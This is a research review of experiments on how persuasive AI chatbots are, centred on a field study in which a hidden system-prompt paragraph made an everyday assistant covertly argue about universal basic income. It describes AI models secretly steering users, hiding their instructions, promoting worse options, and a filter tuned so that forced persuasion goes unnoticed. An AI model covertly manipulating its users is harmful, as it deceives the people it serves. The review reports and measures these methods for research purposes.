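Researchers can also keep the persuader the same and change what listeners believe about it. This belief matters when comparing AI with human persuaders, because listeners may respond differently to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but a 294-word reply that arrives within a second is a strong clue that it is not. In the quiz, 91% of those who talked to Claude and gave a guess identified it as an AI, even though it was instructed to make typos.

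In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which had 5,198 participants in all, two groups talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The chatbot told one group it was human and the other it was an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on the five-point scale (standard error 0.033) immediately afterwards and 0.018 (standard error 0.038) five weeks later. The immediate estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.065 points either way, or 18% of the chatbot's total effect. A large effect of the label is therefore unlikely, at least when the chatbot itself supplies the label. Some participants may not have believed the chatbot's claim to be human, especially since most quiz takers recognised the same release of Claude.

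The quiz provides similar but weaker evidence. About half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and those who did followed their partner's advice about as often as the rest. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another experiment in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as one.

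A 2026 paper by Tomaino and Jung, summarised in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), reported a different result. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with a machine and so become more open to what it tells them.

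These findings may not conflict. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so the effect could be small enough for Chen and colleagues to have missed. People may also argue about immigration regardless of who is listening, but defend their exercise routine only if they might convince someone. The source of the label also differed, and a researcher's description of the partner is probably more believable than a chatbot's description of itself.

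### A warning that the chatbot is biased

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a warning about whose side a chatbot is on, which people can't learn just from being told that it is a machine. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

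Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that chatbots have biases in no particular direction, which their developers try to correct. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party the participant opposed. The stronger version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

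| Before the conversation | Fall in the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | |
| Lighter warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The interval for the stronger warning runs from 16% to 40%. The stronger warning also lowered the share of people who completely abandoned their belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general statement about bias, so the important part was the idea that the chatbot favoured the other side. The warnings left much of the effect intact, as the sponsored labels did in the bookshop.

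The percentages may be too low. DiGiuseppe and Robison had no group that skipped the conversation, so the fall of 1.20 includes any drift in people's answers. Drift probably contributed to the fall, because the researchers selected people who held a mistaken belief, and some of them would have given a more moderate answer the next time anyway. If drift accounted for 0.20 points in every group, the stronger warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34%.

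People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they ignored the chatbot. Tomaino found the reverse with the AI label, as people argued less and changed their opinions more. Both results fit the idea that arguing back protects an opinion. But neither experiment randomly assigned people to argue back, so a third factor, such as distrust, could have caused both the arguing and the resistance. The warning also changed what the chatbot said, even though the model and its instructions stayed the same, because GPT-4.1 had to respond to the extra objections.

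### The audience as part of the effect

The average final opinion therefore depends on the model m, the prompt p and the audience a, and can be written Y(m, p, a). The audience variable includes what people believe about the chatbot and their past experience with it, so the comparison group for a persuasive effect has to come from the same audience.

A photograph and a few sentences to the listener can make as much difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness as a paragraph of advice to the model. GPT-4.1's effect was 40% larger without the stronger warning than with it (1.20 / 0.86 = 1.40). In the 2025 study of eight prompts, the information prompt's effect was 27% larger than the plain prompt's. The two figures come from different countries, topics and models, so which is larger could easily change.

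Comparisons between AI and people also depend on the audience. Claude's lead in the quiz was about three times as large with listeners who had just started as with those on their tenth question. The AI beat the debaters and canvassers in conversations with strangers who had volunteered for paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups of these volunteers, but caution that it may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or doctor.

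An audience can also change while the model and the prompt stay the same. Most people in the group that saw a blank screen had no strong opinion about whether ChatGPT was politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect that to change as politicians increasingly accuse chatbots of taking sides. If it does, the same model and prompt would persuade fewer people than they do in today's experiments.

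## A hidden instruction in an assistant that people use every day

In most persuasion experiments, participants have a conversation that the researchers have arranged. A company that runs a chatbot can instead change the system prompt of an assistant people already use. This happened in May 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied* (2025) lists questions about video games, baseball and a streaming service's return to the name HBO. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of May 14 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering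 for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process.

If xAI's account is right, a small change to a system prompt can alter what a chatbot tells people across a whole platform within hours. But the incident doesn't show whether anyone came to believe the claims, because nobody randomly assigned users to the altered or the normal Grok and measured their opinions. The incident is also a poor guide to how noticeable hidden instructions usually are, because one that nobody noticed would not have made the news.

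### One paragraph added to a working assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested a subtler change and included a control group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default. Users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5, but only 28% did so at least once during the experiment. People who already used another assistant could import a file of their preferences. Everyone used the new assistant for four weeks before the researchers changed anything, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

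In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction for eight weeks.
- 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant.
- 632 also kept the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey.

The instruction concerned universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in UBI as a response to job losses. The assistant argued against each person's existing view, so 903 people were due to hear the case against UBI and 519 the case for it.

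The instruction was a paragraph at the end of the system prompt, under the heading "Private confidential goals". It cast the model as a proponent or opponent of UBI who would "gently guide the conversation" toward that position. If the user was already discussing jobs, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, the model had to explain UBI in passing and add one or two sentences supporting its position. It could do this only once per conversation, and if none of these topics came up, it could not mention UBI. The control group had the same system prompt without this paragraph.

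### Mirrored instructions and unequal delivery

Velez and colleagues tuned the instruction on real conversations from the first four weeks. They sent participants' opening messages to the models again with a draft of the instruction and counted how often the replies mentioned UBI. With the first draft, this happened in 8 of 40 conversations when the model was for UBI and 2 of 40 when it was against. They then revised the instruction with GEPA, a method in which a language model reviews a prompt's results and rewrites the prompt. They scored each version on how often the models raised UBI, how naturally they did so, and how closely the two sides matched. The pro- and anti-UBI instructions shared a template and differed only in the words for the stance. On 100 new opening messages, the models raised UBI in 30% of conversations with the final pro-UBI instruction and 23% with the final anti-UBI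 instruction.

The gap widened once people were using the assistant. Over the eight weeks, UBI came up at least once for 65% of people assigned to hear the case for it and 56% of those assigned to hear the case against. It came up in an average of 3.0 and 1.8 conversations per person, respectively. Replies against UBI also often began by acknowledging its benefits, while replies in favor often went straight to the argument. Two system prompts that differ only in which side they argue can therefore deliver different amounts of persuasion.

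Overall, the assistant also raised UBI far less often than in testing, in only 3.4% of the hidden group's conversations. Part of the drop probably reflects what people had been doing in the first four weeks, when the researchers paid them for tasks such as fact-checking political claims and looking up economic data. Those conversations would have offered more openings to mention UBI than ordinary use. A filter also removed some mentions. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each mention was natural or forced, and if a forced one came in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

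### Small effects from the hidden instruction

The final survey measured opinion with three questions about UBI and guaranteed income. The table gives the persuasive effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The last column shows the change in the share of people who took the assistant's side on a payment of $1,500 a month, with a 95% interval.

| | Effect | 95% interval | Change in share (points) |
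|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction for eight weeks | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

On the five-point answer scale, the hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. The smaller effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.025), and only under a one-sided test, which looks only for movement toward the side argued. Velez and colleagues had committed to that test in advance, so they didn't choose it to make the result significant, but the evidence that the hidden instruction had any effect is weak. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed an effect.

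Many people never received the message. The researchers had expected UBI to come up with nearly everyone, but after five weeks it had come up with only a third. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60% of the hidden group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

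Some mentions did not amount to persuasion because the replies hedged. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by this increase gives a complier effect of 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136), still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

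These figures show where the tenfold gap comes from. Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on persuasion risks, divided persuasion into two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept it. The open conversation reached practically everyone assigned to it, while the hidden arguments reached about half, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five comes from the weaker effect on the people reached:

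0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (1 / 0.51) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5

Even if the assistant had argued its side at least once with everyone, the effect would only have doubled, assuming the additional people responded like the rest. Limited exposure therefore explains less of the gap than the weakness of the arguments people did see.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who gave the assistant more openings to argue about UBI were more persuaded. To predict these openings, they replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction and counted how often the assistant would have argued about UBI. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. However, the persuasive effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings.

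This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. The overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, or roughly 0.03 per conversation. If each conversation were equally effective, the 1.1 extra conversations in the top third would add only about 0.03. A difference between two of the thirds has a standard error of about 0.04, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect an increase that small. People whose conversations often turn to money may also have firmer opinions about UBI, which would hide a benefit from hearing more arguments.

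### A hidden instruction on a subject people were paid to discuss

The researchers had tried a hidden instruction on the same platform in July, before the main experiment. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two system prompts that applied only when social media came up. One told the model to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, and the other to give a balanced account. Both barred the model from revealing its instructions. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, rather than leaving the topic to chance.

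While the prompts were in place, opinion was 0.17 standard deviations more favorable to social media under the one-sided prompt than under the balanced one (0.095 to 0.240). The gap then shrank:

| Time since the researchers removed the prompts | Effect |
|---|---|
| Not yet removed | 0.17 |
| About 3 weeks | 0.10 |
| About 5 to 8 weeks (four surveys) | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 |

Only one of the four surveys in weeks five to eight found a statistically significant effect, and the last estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the initial change came from two questions about harm. People who had talked to the one-sided assistant were less likely to say that heavy use harms young people, or that scientists agree social media is harmful. They were hardly more likely to say that social media keeps people in touch with friends and family, perhaps because most people already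 know that.

The two groups used the same assistant for the same task, so the comparison isolates the system prompt. But the one-sided prompt also told the model to phrase its web searches to find evidence of benefits and to cite those sources, so the effect includes selective sources as well as selective arguments. Because the balanced prompt had the model explain the harms as well, the effect compared with an unmodified assistant could be larger or smaller than 0.17. The researchers did not preregister this test.

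In the pilot, where the topic was guaranteed to come up and the model could make its full case, a concealed instruction had five times the effect of the UBI instruction. This suggests that secrecy did not make the UBI instruction weak. The two tests also differ in subject and timing, so comparing them doesn't show the separate effects of guaranteeing the topic and letting the model make its full case.

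Other experiments have found that hidden steering works well on people who came for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds that a person would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, and more than three quarters of the people they advised still called them helpful. In the bookshop run by Salvi and colleagues, 40.7% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the model was told to nudge them without their noticing. In both studies, the model steered the decision people had asked about, whereas the model given the UBI instruction had to act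 on it in conversations about something else.

### What the tenfold gap compares

Comparing the hidden instruction with the unmodified assistant nearly isolates the effect of the prompt, because both groups used the same software and could choose between the same two models. However, the filter also acted on what the instruction produced, so 0.034 is the combined effect of the instruction and the filter. The filter presumably reduced the number of arguments people saw and made the rest harder to notice. A company could add a filter as easily as an instruction, so it should count as part of the treatment when judging the risk. The news story and the suggested topics don't bias the comparison because every group had them, but they made openings for these arguments more common than in ordinary use.

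The comparison between the hidden instruction and the open conversation changes much more than the wording:

| | Hidden instruction | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The person's everyday assistant | A chat inside a survey |
| Who chose the topic | The user | The researchers |
| Median words from the model about UBI, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Time between the argument and the survey question | Minutes to eight weeks | Minutes |
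| Comparison group | The unmodified assistant | A chat about autumn |

The tenfold gap is therefore the combined effect of all these differences. It doesn't show that a gentle prompt is a tenth as persuasive as a forceful one, or that hiding a persuasive aim reduces its effect by nine tenths.

The delay may explain a good part of it. Among people who had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the hidden instruction's effect was 0.099 and the complier effect was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among those with openings in the previous seven days, the hidden instruction's effect was 0.059. The persuasion seems to fade within days, although people's own behavior determined who was in these groups, so they may differ from the rest. The open conversation's effect would presumably have faded too, as the AI's did in the contest with debaters and canvassers.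 Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks after the first because the hidden instruction had so little effect, so it isn't known how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

The average also conceals a difference between the two sides. The hidden instruction moved opponents of UBI 0.057 standard deviations toward it and supporters 0.022 away from it. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. Its effect was thus about four times as large as the hidden instruction's for opponents and nineteen times as large for supporters. These are rough figures from an analysis the researchers had not planned, but they fit the unequal delivery of the two instructions. Supporters were not hard to persuade, as the open conversation showed, but they had encountered fewer and milder hidden arguments.

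Separating the causes would take an experiment that changed one thing at a time, such as giving some people the forceful instruction in their everyday assistant and others the gentle one in a survey chat about UBI. Velez and colleagues partly addressed this without new participants. They selected 437 conversations in which the hidden instruction had led the assistant to mention UBI in its first reply, and generated a new reply to each opening message under the forceful instruction. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the original, gentle reply higher in 67% of pairs. The gentle replies had an advantage only where the forceful reply also mentioned UBI. Users would therefore probably like the assistant less if it pushed harder, but the reward model only predicts their preferences, and its scores don't show whether they would be persuaded.

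### How often the chance to persuade arises

Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasive conversations are rare when people use chatbots on their own terms. On their platform, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran. Economic problems came up in 1.8% and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%. About 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, even though the experiment ran in the months before them and 83% of the participants had voted in 2024.

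Data on Claude are similar. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations, close to the share for home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. The political share depends on the definition, and a September 2026 analysis by Anthropic that included public policy and social issues put it at 5.75%. Requests for a recommendation on how to vote made up about 0.01% of conversations.

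However, the paper's data suggest that the assistant missed most of its chances to raise UBI in the hidden group. A classifier estimated that each participant had about 18 conversations in which the assistant could have raised it, and the assistant did so in 11% of them. The classifier may have counted too many conversations as suitable. But if it was even roughly right, the instruction to be brief and unobtrusive limited exposure at least as much as a lack of suitable conversations did. With the forceful instruction, the assistant raised UBI in 58% of its replies to the 437 opening messages, though the researchers had chosen messages that had already led to a mention. Exposure therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a less cautious company could increase it at a greater risk of being noticed.

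Openings are also more common at some times than others. Free Systems found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. Some voters bring up politics themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for help voting strategically in a mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. An assistant with a hidden instruction about that race would not have needed to change the subject. The eight-week experiment can't show how well such an instruction would have worked, because almost no one asks an assistant what to think about UBI.

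### What users noticed

People whose assistant had the hidden instruction agreed slightly more than the control group that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (0.11 each). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from manipulating its users.

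The negative effect is small, and each of these four results only just reached significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049). Trust in the assistant did not fall measurably, and neither did the number of messages people sent. But everyone was paid $4 a week to use the assistant, so the message count is weak evidence that ordinary customers would stay. Customers with other assistants to choose from might leave more readily. People noticed the persuasion far more in the open conversation, where their sense that the model was trying to persuade them was 1.55 standard deviations higher than in the chat about autumn.

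Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect a hidden instruction by auditing a chatbot's replies, since covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. This should work well for an instruction that applies to everyone. In the tests before launch, the chatbot mentioned UBI in response to roughly a quarter of opening messages, so a few dozen well-chosen questions would have revealed the instruction. Detection would be harder if the instruction depended on the user's opinions, as it did here, because a company couldn't infer an auditor's opinions from a new account with no history.

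Reading the system prompt would be a more direct check if companies published it reliably. After the "white genocide" replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*. Two months later, the company blamed a series of antisemitic replies on wording in Grok's system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison looked for one of the quoted sentences in the prompts xAI had published, but it wasn't there. He noted that the company was updating the public copy by hand.

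### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude from these results that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. These experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun, but the danger also depends on how often such conversations happen. The team's own experiment is the best available evidence that this distinction matters, because it measured both effects in the same population with the same questions.

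The paper lists several ways the experiment made persuasion easier than normal. It used an issue on which opinions are weakly held, paid people to keep talking to the assistant and encouraged economic topics halfway through. Other features made persuasion harder. The experiment used only a deliberately restrained instruction in the system prompt, without the persuasion training that increased some models' effects in earlier experiments. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive material. They also answered a question about UBI every week, which may have encouraged them to give the same answer each time. It isn't clear which set of biases is larger.

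A company would probably also have a different aim from the experiment's. A company that wanted more support for UBI would argue for it with everyone, including people who already agreed, so the effect on average opinion could be smaller than the 0.057 found among opponents.

Several commentators had reached similar conclusions before the experiment appeared. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. On those figures, campaigning with a chatbot is somewhat cheaper, but the advantage is much smaller than the survey results suggest.

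Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects in the American midterms. In one campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters messaged. This is useful evidence about attention, but it comes from a single campaign. Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is much weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, and the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But advertisements are not conversations, and so many other things affect an election that a one-point effect would be too small to detect in these figures.

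Models may sometimes be more persuasive in ordinary life than in experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that the real-world impact seems low so far, but argues that experiments may also understate what models can do. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-4o's written arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of those written by people on a Reddit forum for changing each other's minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted the same model's comments on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile. The model had invented identities for itself, including a trauma counselor, which few university ethics boards would approve. The size of the difference means little, because hired raters judged the arguments in the first test and the forum's users judged them in the second. People on that forum also ask for arguments against their views, so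 the model did not have to wait for a relevant topic to come up.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that reducing persuasion to a change in survey answers leaves out how people interpret the machine they are talking to. This objection applies to both the field experiment and the surveys. In transcripts of people discussing conspiracy theories with a chatbot, Wardle and colleagues found some who dismissed its arguments because they considered it naive or too trusting of official sources. Interviews with the hidden group could show whether people overlooked the sentences about UBI or noticed and discounted them. If they overlooked the sentences, a longer argument might work better, but if they discounted them, it might only annoy them.

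Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, takes the opposing view that AI persuasion is already affecting electoral politics, because models let political actors produce large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding material. The eight-week experiment doesn't refute this, since it tested one instruction in one assistant rather than large amounts of material from many sources. A small average effect can also add up to a large total one, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election. They estimated that the hidden instruction caused a shift of 1 percentage point, with an interval that includes zero and extends to 3.7. If the central estimate is right, a provider with 20 million users could shift about 200,000 of them, assuming views on candidates move as easily as views on UBI, which the researchers doubt.
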